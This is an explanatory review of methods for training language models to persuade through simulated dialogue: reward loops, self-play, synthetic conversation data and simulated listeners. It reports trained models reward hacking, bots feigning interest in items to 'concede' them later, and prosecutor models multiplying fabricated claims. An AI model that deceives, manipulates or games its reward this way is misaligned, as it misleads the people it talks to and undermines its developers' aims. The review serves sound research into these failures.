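# Training AI systems to be more persuasive and adaptable through dialogue and roleplay with other models

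## How a model can learn from conversations with other models

Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which word fragment a large language model writes next. Developers set most of these weights by training the model on text that people wrote. They can then train it further on conversations with other models. For example, one model plays a salesperson and another plays a customer. The salesperson's performance is scored at the end, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers have used this method to train models to negotiate, to play bluffing games and, most directly, to persuade, which means changing what another party believes or does.

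*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, distinguishes three roles that an AI system can play: persuader, target of persuasion, and judge of the exchange. Models can fill all three roles during training, so the persuader can practice in thousands of conversations without human participants. However, it may learn more about persuading models than about persuading people.

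### One pass through the loop

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the researcher specifies only who the participants are, what each of them wants, when the conversation stops, and how to score it. An invented example shows how the rest of the method follows from these choices.

One model, the persuader, plays a doctor who wants a patient to start taking a daily blood-pressure tablet. A second model, the simulated listener, plays the patient, a 58-year-old who feels fine, remembers that similar pills made his father dizzy, and starts out 30% convinced the tablet is a good idea. The doctor opens with the risks of untreated high blood pressure, and the patient replies that he feels perfectly well. The doctor asks what worries him about the tablet, the patient mentions his father, and the doctor proposes a low dose and a check after four weeks. After three exchanges,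 the software prompts the patient model to rate how convinced it is again, and the rating is 60%. The difference, 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, is the belief shift. Here it serves as the reward, the number that training is meant to raise.

A model learns little from one conversation, because there is nothing to compare it with. So the software runs the same scenario several times, and each run goes differently because a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose four runs give belief shifts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35. Subtracting their average, 0.20, gives the runs scores of −0.15, −0.10, +0.10 and +0.15. Training then changes the doctor model's weights slightly, making the words it wrote in the two better runs more probable and those in the two worse runs less probable. (A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, also divides these differences by their spread.) The updated model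 then has the next batch of conversations, and the cycle repeats.

In this simple version, every word in a conversation gets the conversation's score, so the doctor model's "good morning" earns as much credit as the offer of a low dose. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) objects to end-of-conversation rewards because they carry almost no information about which move produced the outcome.

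Published experiments closely resemble the invented one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,121 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. A small model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The juror reported its probability of convicting after each of three turns. The reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

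### Imitation, reward and the choice of partner

More simply, the developer in the invented case could have kept the two best conversations and trained the doctor model to reproduce the doctor's lines. This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to imitate example texts. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes training much smaller models this way on about 1,700 successful persuasion conversations from a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The examples need not all be conversations. Of the 8,244 examples in the training mixture in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), 3,312 are dialogues and the rest are questions and answers about simulated users' histories and preferences.

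Imitation keeps a model close to its examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries messages, has them scored and is adjusted accordingly, can produce messages that no example contains. Its results depend on the starting model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning significantly raised the persuasive gains of a model with 3 billion weights, but they stayed below those of the leading large models. Many projects use imitation first, to give the model a decent starting point, and then reinforcement learning.

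The score can come from the listener or from a judge model, usually a strong general-purpose one, that grades the finished transcript. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 score every participant on seven criteria, including goal completion (0 to 10) and the effect on the relationship (−5 to 5), and used the total as the reward.

If the developer keeps the patient model's weights fixed while the doctor model learns, the patient is called a frozen partner. Its habits stay the same throughout training, which keeps training stable but also lets the doctor model memorize them. The alternative is self-play, in which the partner is the same model or a copy that also changes. Jiang and colleagues use an extreme form of self-play in which a single model plays every role in the conversation and each role's result is used to update the same weights.

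Whatever the arrangement, training optimizes only the reward. Suppose the patient model raises its number whenever the doctor mentions a clinical trial. The doctor model will learn to mention a trial in every message, whether or not the trial exists. This is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximizes the measured reward while bypassing or damaging the goal the reward was meant to represent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a standard example from outside language, in which a program playing a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. In conversation, reward hacking can be cruder than inventing a trial. Jiang and colleagues often saw their models repeat the game's instructions or mix several languages in one message, and they report that training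 easily failed without countermeasures.

### Persuasion, manipulation and adaptability

A doctor model might move the patient from 30% to 60%, a belief shift of 0.30, either by giving him true figures about strokes or by telling him, without evidence, that he will not live to see his granddaughter's wedding.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion, by which they mean any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which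 forcibly narrows a person's options, is not a form of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion slightly differently, by whether people are fully aware of how someone is influencing them.

Definitions vary in the training literature. Wei and colleagues, for instance, put threats and false information on the same list of "misaligned" persuasion strategies. The definitions all concern how a belief changed, which a reward for belief shift doesn't measure. Finding out requires reading the persuader's messages and checking them against the evidence.

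Researchers also measure two different things under the name "adaptability." One is whether a persuader changes its approach to fit the partner within a conversation, as the doctor model did when the father came up. Bozdag and colleagues note that skilled human persuaders do this in real time and that it remains hard to model and evaluate in AI systems. The other is whether a persuader does well with partners or tasks it never met in training, which Liu and colleagues test by switching the model that plays the listener. A persuader can have one ability without the other. A fixed script that happened to work on every patient would score well with new partners without adapting to anyone, while a doctor model that had learned to respond to one simulated patient's moods might do poorly with another patient.

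### Why self-play worked in Go

The hope behind much of this work comes from board games. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from a 1995 backgammon program through to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It started with random weights and the rules of the game. One network chose the moves for both sides, helped by a search through possible continuations. Each finished game was scored under the rules as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to predict that result better and to prefer the moves the search had favoured, and the adjusted network played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four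 hours of training, and it lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. In Go, it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

Self-play worked in Go largely because the rules settle who won, whatever the players say. In a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient about a tablet, success is measured only by a number from the patient model or a grade from a judge model, and both can be wrong. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies of language models and found them concentrated in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They also tested several judge models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer in 36% of them, and in 75% when given explicit marking criteria.

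An exact score can still reward poor messages. Jiang and colleagues also trained on Werewolf, a party game in which hidden "werewolves" try to persuade the villagers to vote out one of their own. The rules decide the winner, and training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. But one team wins every game even if everyone argues badly, so the winning side's poor messages were rewarded too.

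The number of possible moves is another obstacle. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, while a language model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and one message may take dozens of such choices. The theory of self-play is also best established for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and few conversations with a doctor work that way.

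The most important difference between learning to play Go and learning to persuade may be the audience. AlphaZero could train without people because the rules for winning at Go are the same against any opponent. A model playing a patient is only a stand-in for a real one, and often a poor one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that ordinary assistant models playing human users let the other party divert them too easily and were bad at ending conversations. Akbulut and colleagues make the general point that a test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation.

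Even in board games, the skills networks learned through self-play were narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi, or Japanese chess, cannot play Go well.

### The negotiating bots of 2017

Facebook's AI laboratory ran into most of these problems early. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two negotiators chatted to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each had private point values for the items. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each negotiator, but the values were set so that they could never both score 10. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The task therefore gave an exact score, which most persuasion lacks.

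The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid volunteers online and trained a small neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then trained it further in 4,086 simulated conversations against a copy of the imitator whose weights stayed fixed, using the points it scored as the reward. Facebook's general-audience account, *Deal or no deal?*, describes this as practice "against itself", and Lewis and colleagues call it self-play, though it doesn't meet the stricter definition because the partner wasn't learning. They also tried a look-ahead method in which the bot drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected result.

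The scores below are average points, the bot's first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Bot | Against the simulated partner | Against people | Deals reached with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
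| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the bot's results against the simulated partner, but it lowered the bot's average score against people from 4.7 to 4.3 without look-ahead and from 5.2 to 4.6 with it. Lewis and colleagues report that the trained bots beat the imitators in negotiations with humans, which holds if one counts only completed deals or compares the bot's points with its partner's. But many more people walked away from the trained bots, which tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitator, while people often preferred zero points to giving in. The bots also learned, without being programmed to do so, to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later.

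The experiment became famous because the bots' language drifted away from English when the researchers updated both at once. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces an exchange in which one bot keeps writing variants of that phrase and the other answers "i can i i everything else". Such exchanges sometimes still ended in a deal, and the reward counted points without favouring English. The researchers' remedy was to freeze the partner bot and add one round of imitating human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, though headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* made the drift sound like an emergency.

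Later methods have replaced this one. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) scored bots on the same task for human-like and varied language as well as for points. Today's experiments start from large models that already write good English, whereas the 2017 network had to learn it from a few thousand chats. The drift still occurs, as the mixed languages in Jiang and colleagues' runs show, and part of their remedy is again to begin by imitating good conversations.

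The table also shows why a single success rate is not enough to judge whether this kind of training works. A persuader may improve against the model it practised with but fail with an unfamiliar one, or do well with unfamiliar models but drive people away, as the negotiating bots did. It may also persuade people while making false claims. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom, the training that made the prosecutor models more convincing to a stubborn juror also increased their fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six.

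## Producing training conversations: roles, scenarios and filtering

A developer needs thousands of good conversations to train a persuader by imitation, but people have recorded few. PersuasionForGood, a public collection, has 1,017 chats in which participants tried to talk each other into giving to charity. Conversations on other subjects are even harder to collect. *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a father persuading his rebellious daughter to avoid conflicts at school. Researchers can't easily recruit such a father, and a volunteer playing him may not be convincing. Many projects therefore have models write the conversations.

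In the usual process, a model turns a list of topics into scenarios, each with characters, a situation and a goal. One or two models then write conversations for each scenario until a stopping rule ends them. A filter removes bad conversations, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the persuader's lines in the rest.

### A scenario card

Jin and colleagues' data set, DailyPersuasion, contains 13,000 scenarios, all written by GPT-4. This is one of them, slightly reworded.

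| Field | Content | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | Cooking and stress relief | Pushes the model towards a topic it might not have chosen |
| Background | Alex is stressed from work and eats instant noodles every night to save money. Alex's roommate Mia notices. | Gives the listener a reason to resist and the persuader something to work with |
| Goal | Persuade Alex that cooking can be a cheap way to relieve stress | Tells the persuader what to aim for and defines success |
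| Strategies | Budget-friendly recipes, time-management tips, shared celebrations and others | Offers a menu of moves for each turn |

Jin and colleagues used keywords to vary the scenarios because GPT-4 kept returning to a few subjects, such as fitness, when it invented scenarios from examples alone. They picked 128 keywords by hand, had GPT-4 extend the list to 580, and combined keywords in pairs, which allows about 168,000 combinations. For the strategies, they gave GPT-4 a guideline based on principles from psychology, such as scarcity and social proof (people tend to do what others do). Human annotators then checked 100 scenarios and found that 89% fitted their keywords and 81% were reasonable.

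GPT-4 writes both Mia's lines and Alex's, so it can see everything on this card from the start, including what will win Alex over. With two separate models, a developer can give each one information that the other lacks. *MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, does this for insurance sales. One simulated customer is a married 35-year-old technician with a child in primary school, a car and a modest income. Customers' instructions can also include a health record and whether they have bought insurance before. The seller has to ask to find out anything about the customer, because its own instructions contain only the product details and a task. The task was at first a single line about selling a critical-illness policy for 288 yuan a month.

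### The first methods, 2023 to 2024

The early projects aimed to produce helpful assistants, and most of their problems involved keeping two models in their roles. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two copies of GPT-3.5, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. A model listed 50 roles for each side and 10 tasks for every pair of roles, which made 25,000 conversations. Another prompt made each vague task specific.

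In CAMEL, the assistant sometimes started giving the instructions, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs kept thanking each other. The prompts therefore forbid swapping roles, and the software ends a conversation if the instructing model writes an agreed marker or gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts instructing, or after 40 messages. Later projects used filters to do much of what these rules did.

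In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) generated conversations more cheaply by having ChatGPT write both sides of each conversation at once. They took the topics from questions on Quora and Stack Overflow. They got 111,500 conversations for about $100, though the answers were shorter than ChatGPT's usual ones. For a later version, they had a second ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's answers one at a time.

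*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used two separate ChatGPT instances to produce UltraChat, a collection of about 1.5 million conversations. The instance playing the user tended to start acting as an assistant when it saw only the conversation so far, so the researchers gave it personalities to adopt. Their filter removed excessive politeness, including "thank you" and the reply to it. The model they trained on the result scored 9.02 out of 10, against 8.96 for the best open rival. ChatGPT both wrote the training data and judged the models, so such a small gap is weak evidence that the new model was better.

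In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) tested whether filtering helped, which none of these projects did. A model with 7 billion weights played characters such as a doctor or a shopkeeper, who had to work through a planned series of questions with a client played by a model with 30 billion weights. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations of up to eight turns and measured how many planned steps each conversation completed by comparing the smaller model's wording with the plan. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on different selections of these conversations and ran 100 new conversations with each fine-tuned version.

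| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Steps completed | Conversations reaching a planned ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 2.15 | 26% |
| All | 2.22 | 29% |
| A random 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| The best 10% | 2.37 | 30% |
| The best 5% | 2.54 | 36% |
| The best 1% | 2.31 | 29% |

Training on selected conversations helped, but training on all of them did almost nothing. The best 1% worked less well than the best 5%, probably because too few conversations were left to learn from. The best-5% model's automatic score rose, and nine human judges rated it above the others on five of six questions. A model trained on conversations with at least five completed steps also had a higher automatic score, but the judges rated it no better than the untrained model, or worse, on several questions. Both models still made mistakes. In one conversation, the best-5% model stopped following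 the plan after its first message. In another, the five-step model went back to its first question and got stuck in a loop.

### Writing persuasive conversations

Persuasive conversations are harder to generate because the listener has to resist believably. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play the rebellious daughter, it might answer that it was an AI assistant and didn't have conflicts with others. Asking it to narrate a story about a father and his daughter worked better. Human annotators judged 96% of the narrated conversations natural and faithful to the scenario, compared with 84% of those produced by two GPT-4s playing the roles.

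DailyPersuasion has 76,000 of these narrated conversations, averaging about five turns. GPT-4 also wrote a short passage of reasoning before each of the persuader's replies, identifying what the listener wants and choosing a strategy. ChatGPT checked 600 replies against their strategies and judged that 99.1% matched. Researchers still use the data set. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), for example, uses its scenarios for tests with a model as judge.

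Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication is All You Need*, criticize these conversations as brief, simple in their logic and unnatural in their flow. Their own system repairs conversations while models write them. A persuader and a listener, both GPT-3.5, exchange messages. In one scenario, the persuader has to convince the listener to pick flowers in a cemetery, while the listener's instructions are to resist and, if possible, talk the persuader out of it. The other models then work on each exchange:

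- A quality monitor sends back messages that are incomplete, repetitive or off topic.
- A refinement model deletes padding such as "I understand your concerns".
- An annotator scores how far each speaker's view has moved so far, from 0 to 1.
- A regulator checks that any change of mind follows from what came before and that the speakers aren't reusing old strategies. It also ends the conversation once they agree or run out of new points.
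- A final model smooths the finished text.

The researchers checked a set of 200 conversations, nearly half of them about social taboos, which models often refuse to argue for. In one test, people rewrote 400 messages in their own words, and pairs of annotators tried to pick out the machine's version. Both annotators chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The test was easy to pass because the human versions kept the model's content and often much of its phrasing. Whole conversations did less well. On a scale from 1 to 3, annotators gave them 2.97 for replying logically but only 2.34 for introducing new information, and they complained of repeated arguments and formal language. Ma and colleagues didn't train a persuader on the data, so it's unclear how much the extra steps used to generate it would help one.

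MADS trains persuaders and improves the seller's instructions in the process. User agents play the customers, a dialogue agent plays the seller, and an optimization agent reviews the finished conversations. The optimization agent assigns the customer one of 16 attitudes at every turn, from refusal to acceptance, and records whether the customer agreed to buy. It also scores how realistic, relevant, consistent, efficient and human-like the speakers were, and the developers use those scores to drop weak conversations. It then writes a new sales procedure for the seller to use in the next round. After two such revisions, the seller's success rate with simulated customers rose from 12.5% to 25% for insurance and from 32.5% to 45% for cars.

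The system limits how often customers may accept, because a seller that completely overpowers the customer can derail the conversation. It also gives many customers a star sign or a Myers-Briggs personality type. Models are trained on a lot of text about what Scorpios are supposedly like, so a single word changes the customer's behaviour a lot. The researchers measured variety by how unpredictable a customer's next attitude was, given the current one, on a scale where 0 means fully predictable and 1 means that all 16 attitudes are equally likely. Demographic details alone gave 0.47, and adding star signs raised this to 0.63. Six subject areas of DailyPersuasion scored between 0.39 and 0.52, although the 16 attitudes were designed for sales.

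Other recent projects use real conversations or human writers early in the process. For *PersuaRL*, a system for selling motor insurance, trained annotators wrote 50 example conversations, and insurance experts checked the agent's lines for accuracy. GPT-4o then wrote 25 conversations from each of several candidate prompts. The team filtered prompts as well as conversations, generating the full data set with the prompt that produced the most top-scoring conversations (*PersuaRL*, 2026). In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) added a third model to simulated sales calls. At each turn, it identified the stage of the call and showed the seller a relevant example from a real call. The resulting data set contained 2,000 conversations.

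### How much the trained models improved

The table below compares models before and after fine-tuning on synthetic conversations, leaving out any later training.

| Study | Model trained | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | People rate single replies from 1 to 5 | 2.35 | 4.19 |
| MADS | Mistral, 7 billion | A simulated user gives money | 14% | 30% |
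| *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Model listeners accept | 51% | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4 scores replies from 1 to 10, averaged over six sales skills | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Only the first of these used human judges, and they rated written replies that weren't aimed at changing their own minds. Still, that result is large, and it put the fine-tuned model slightly above GPT-4 itself, which scored 4.01.

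Model judges can be misleading here. When Jin and colleagues further trained their finished persuader on increasing numbers of the human conversations in PersuasionForGood, its replies became more like the human ones, but its win rate with ChatGPT as judge fell from 82% to 55%. They suggest that the model may have lost some general persuasiveness, or that ChatGPT may prefer a certain style.

In the MADS experiment, the models practised selling insurance and then took OpenAI's Make Me Pay test, in which a model tries to talk a user into giving money. Mistral improved the most of the three models. A Qwen model that already succeeded 40% of the time rose only to 46%. The absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up, since GPT-4o scored 36% in this experiment and 1% in OpenAI's own report.

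Baidu also tried the approach on a sample of 80,000 real customers. A speech model trained with the system converted 2.24% of them, compared with 1.83% for the previous system, or about four more sales or sign-ups per thousand people. But the old system was a text agent connected to a speech synthesizer, while the new one handled audio directly, so the training conversations may explain only part of the gain. The researchers also did not have people assess the quality of the simulated conversations.

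The most dramatic number in the table, the jump from 51% to 95%, needs some explanation. Bayesian persuasion is a theory from economics about how a well-informed party can choose what to reveal in order to sway a rational listener. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the persuader applies it by describing its own honesty. Suppose a car seller always calls a good car good, and admits to calling a bad car good 80% of the time. A buyer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the car is good, and who then hears that it is good, should raise that estimate to

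0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

That may be enough to tip the decision, although the buyer has only the seller's word for the 80%.

The researchers tested one style that writes out such calculations and another that makes the same argument in everyday language. They fine-tuned the small Qwen models on DeepSeek-V3.1's successful conversations, separately for each set-up. The jump to 95% came with the calculating style, when the persuader was given all the probabilities and payoffs in advance. When it had to work them out from the story, similar training raised its success only from 76% to 78%. So the small model seems to have learned mainly how to lay out an argument from numbers it already had.

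Zhang and colleagues saw the smallest gain, and imitation may even have hurt their model's performance. They applied reinforcement learning to two versions, one of which had first been fine-tuned to imitate conversations, and gave both the same guidance during calls. The version without this fine-tuning averaged 6.5, compared with 5.8 for the fine-tuned one.

### What filtering for success can and cannot do

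Filtering changes how common a move is in the training data. If one simulated doctor in ten asks the patient what worries him, and those conversations succeed more often, a larger share of the remaining conversations will include the question, and the trained model will ask it more. But if no simulated doctor asks, filtering cannot add the question. The model also learns nothing from the discarded conversations, although Ulmer and colleagues suggest using them as examples of what to avoid.

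Filtering for success also keeps bad arguments that happened to work. In a test in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, DeepSeek-V3.2 played both sides, and the persuader's messages contained correct calculations, wrong ones, or ones that had no bearing on the decision. Listeners that knew the theory accepted 80% of the messages with correct calculations, 75% of those with irrelevant ones and 56% of those with wrong ones. If a developer started with equal numbers of correct and wrong messages and kept only those that succeeded, about 41% of the remaining messages (56 out of 136) would contain wrong calculations, down from 50%. A model trained on them would learn the errors as examples of success.

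Weak listeners make this worse. The same study found that small models such as Qwen3-0.6B accept very readily, apparently without much reasoning, so nearly any message would pass a filter that relied on them. With a stricter listener or several attempts at each scenario, passing would depend less on luck, but neither change would remove a false claim that reliably persuades the listener.

That requires a separate fact check, which most of these filters don't include. The human annotators of DailyPersuasion assessed whether conversations were natural and followed the scenario. Ma and colleagues' quality monitor detects incomplete, repeated or off-topic messages. The MADS evaluator considers factual accuracy, but only as part of a consistency score from 0 to 3. A conversation in which a doctor falsely tells the patient that the tablet has no side effects could easily pass the first two checks.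 The same problem arises when developers fine-tune on successful conversations between people, because people also exaggerate.

### Learning from a stronger model or from oneself

Most of the gains above come from distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. GPT-4 wrote the conversations for a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them for Qwen models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion. Distillation is a cheap way to get a small model that persuades nearly as well as a large one. With the two Bayesian styles, the fine-tuned 4-billion-weight model matched DeepSeek-V3.1 or trailed it by no more than two percentage points in every set-up.

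A student model can sometimes beat its teacher's ordinary performance, as the LLaMA model did in the human ratings. GPT-4 had an easier task when it wrote the training data, because it had a list of strategies and controlled both characters. In the comparison, it had to answer a listener it didn't control. But this doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available, and who therefore needs the model to learn from its own attempts.

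Ulmer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, because the agent learned from lines it had written itself, though it had help from a larger model that played the client and from plans that people had edited. Two other projects added a stage of self-improvement after distillation. In one, Xu and colleagues had their model write four answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the one ChatGPT ranked highest.

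Jin and colleagues did something similar for whole conversations. Their model, PersuGPT, wrote two possible replies and continued the conversation from each with a second LLaMA model, which was trained on the listeners' lines in DailyPersuasion. GPT-4 chose the better continuation, and training made PersuGPT more likely to write the reply that led to it and less likely to write the other. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-4's choices matched human choices 85% of the time. With ChatGPT judging, PersuGPT's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48% to 60%. Human ratings rose much less, from 4.22 to 4.35.

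In both projects the model generated its own examples, but a stronger model selected the good ones. Without a stronger model, the developer has to rely on a fixed rule or on the model's own evaluations. Repeating the cycle is also risky because faults that pass the filter can become more common in the next round. In a few early trials of repeated self-talk, Ulmer and colleagues saw small improvements at first, then instability when too few conversations passed the filter.

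## Building the simulated listener

A persuader trained to shift its listener's beliefs learns whatever works on that listener, such as mentioning clinical trials to the simulated patient who yielded at any mention of one. So when developers build the listener, they also partly decide what the persuader will learn, whether or not they mean to.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) showed how much can depend on the choice of listener. It compared five leading models with a template that repeated at every turn that the proposition was true (or false, if it was arguing against it) and gave no reasons. Of these six persuaders, the template came second when the listener was an ordinary model asked to play a person, but last when the listener was one the researchers had built to weigh arguments. A persuader trained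 against the first listener could easily learn to repeat its claim without supporting it.

### A model told to play a person

The simplest listener is a general-purpose model with a short instruction. Moore and colleagues tested a version that instructs the model to reply as the participant and then report its current agreement with the proposition as a number from 0 to 1. Many projects add a persona, such as Baidu's insurance customers, who each have an age, job and family. The model's default behavior determines how the listener changes its mind.

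Those habits differ from people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite challenges, and mark the replies that changed their minds. The data included 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the posters and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

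The models also made different kinds of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had succeeded. Yet the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A common check on trained persuaders is to try them on a second model, but success there may only show that the two models share preferences that people don't have.

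In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion. Five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction, but their predictions of a person's final opinion were off by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by less each time.

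They also found that all six models failed without the real starting opinions, and that the personas did not make up for the loss. The models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, either. People disagreed widely about this, but each model tended to rate the same comments highly whichever persona it was playing. A persuader trained on such listeners could therefore do well with one message for everybody.

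Simulated listeners can also overreact to persuasion. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, a 2025 study of messages promoting environmentally friendly behaviour, simulated participants reported much larger changes than real ones, who barely changed. Simulated users also seem too easy to deal with in tasks other than persuasion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which AI agents help customers. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agents succeeded more often than they did with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Its first attempt at a remedy combines pairs of simulators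 with complementary habits.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated participants reproduced the human outcome in all three experiments on individuals and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating AI assistants.

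These findings are compatible if models are better at predicting which way people will move on average than at predicting how far a particular person will move, or which message will move them. The average direction may be enough for a researcher deciding which experiment to run, but reinforcement learning needs those more specific predictions because it depends on small differences between attempts at the same conversation.

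### PersuArena: a hidden reason to resist

Liu and colleagues tried to make the listener harder to persuade and give it better reasons for resisting. Their environment, PersuArena, gives each listener a hidden profile and a procedure for making decisions. They built it for a training method that measures the listener's openness after every turn. The 120 test scenarios cover health, finance, work, education and personal relationships.

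The profile includes the listener's motivation, a secret, and how far the listener trusts the persuader's ability, good intentions and integrity. Its most important entry is the kind of resistance. The invented blood-pressure patient could have any of the four:

| Kind of resistance | What the patient might say | What is meant to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrenched belief | "Those tablets do more harm than good." | Strong evidence |
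| Identity threat | "I'm not the sort of man who takes pills." | A way to agree without losing face |
| Autonomy resistance | "Don't tell me what to do." | A real choice |
| Ambivalent avoidance | "I know I should, but not just yet." | Help in sorting out mixed feelings |

The persuader can't see any of this and has to find it out by asking. Three rules describe how the listener should change during the conversation. Pressure and repetition make it more resistant and can undo earlier progress. If the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently immune to it. The listener also loses trust more easily than it gains it.

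A conversation can end in five states. The listener may accept, reject, or accept on condition that one outside item checks out, such as a price quote. It may also end the conversation without a yes or no. If it is still undecided when the turns run out, the result is recorded as pending. At every turn, the listener's instructions tell it to go through these checks in order and stop at the first that applies:

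1. If the persuader's last two or more turns added nothing new, end the conversation without a decision.
2. If the persuader hasn't made a concrete request yet, keep talking.
3. If the request goes against the listener's values, reject it.
4. If the request is reasonable, look at the listener's concerns. Accept if they are all resolved, or accept conditionally if only an outside check remains. Reject if a core concern is still open and the latest message did nothing about it. Otherwise keep talking and say what is unresolved.
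5. If the listener needs time to think alone, end the conversation without a decision.

In one test scenario, Elena Hartley, a hospital's chief medical officer, has to persuade Marcus Webb, its head of critical care, to replace a sepsis-warning protocol that he helped pioneer. Webb's resistance comes from an entrenched belief. He is also hiding that his protocol contributed to two complications last year and that he fears a change would reopen the review.

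In an invented opening turn, Hartley says that the accreditation review is in six weeks and she needs Webb's signature. She has only just started, so the conversation hasn't stalled. Her request is concrete, and nothing about it goes against Webb's values. But he doubts that the patients in the trials resembled his own, and the deadline doesn't resolve that doubt. The fourth check therefore leads to a rejection, probably a sharp one, because under his profile any hint of an administrative motive makes him escalate.

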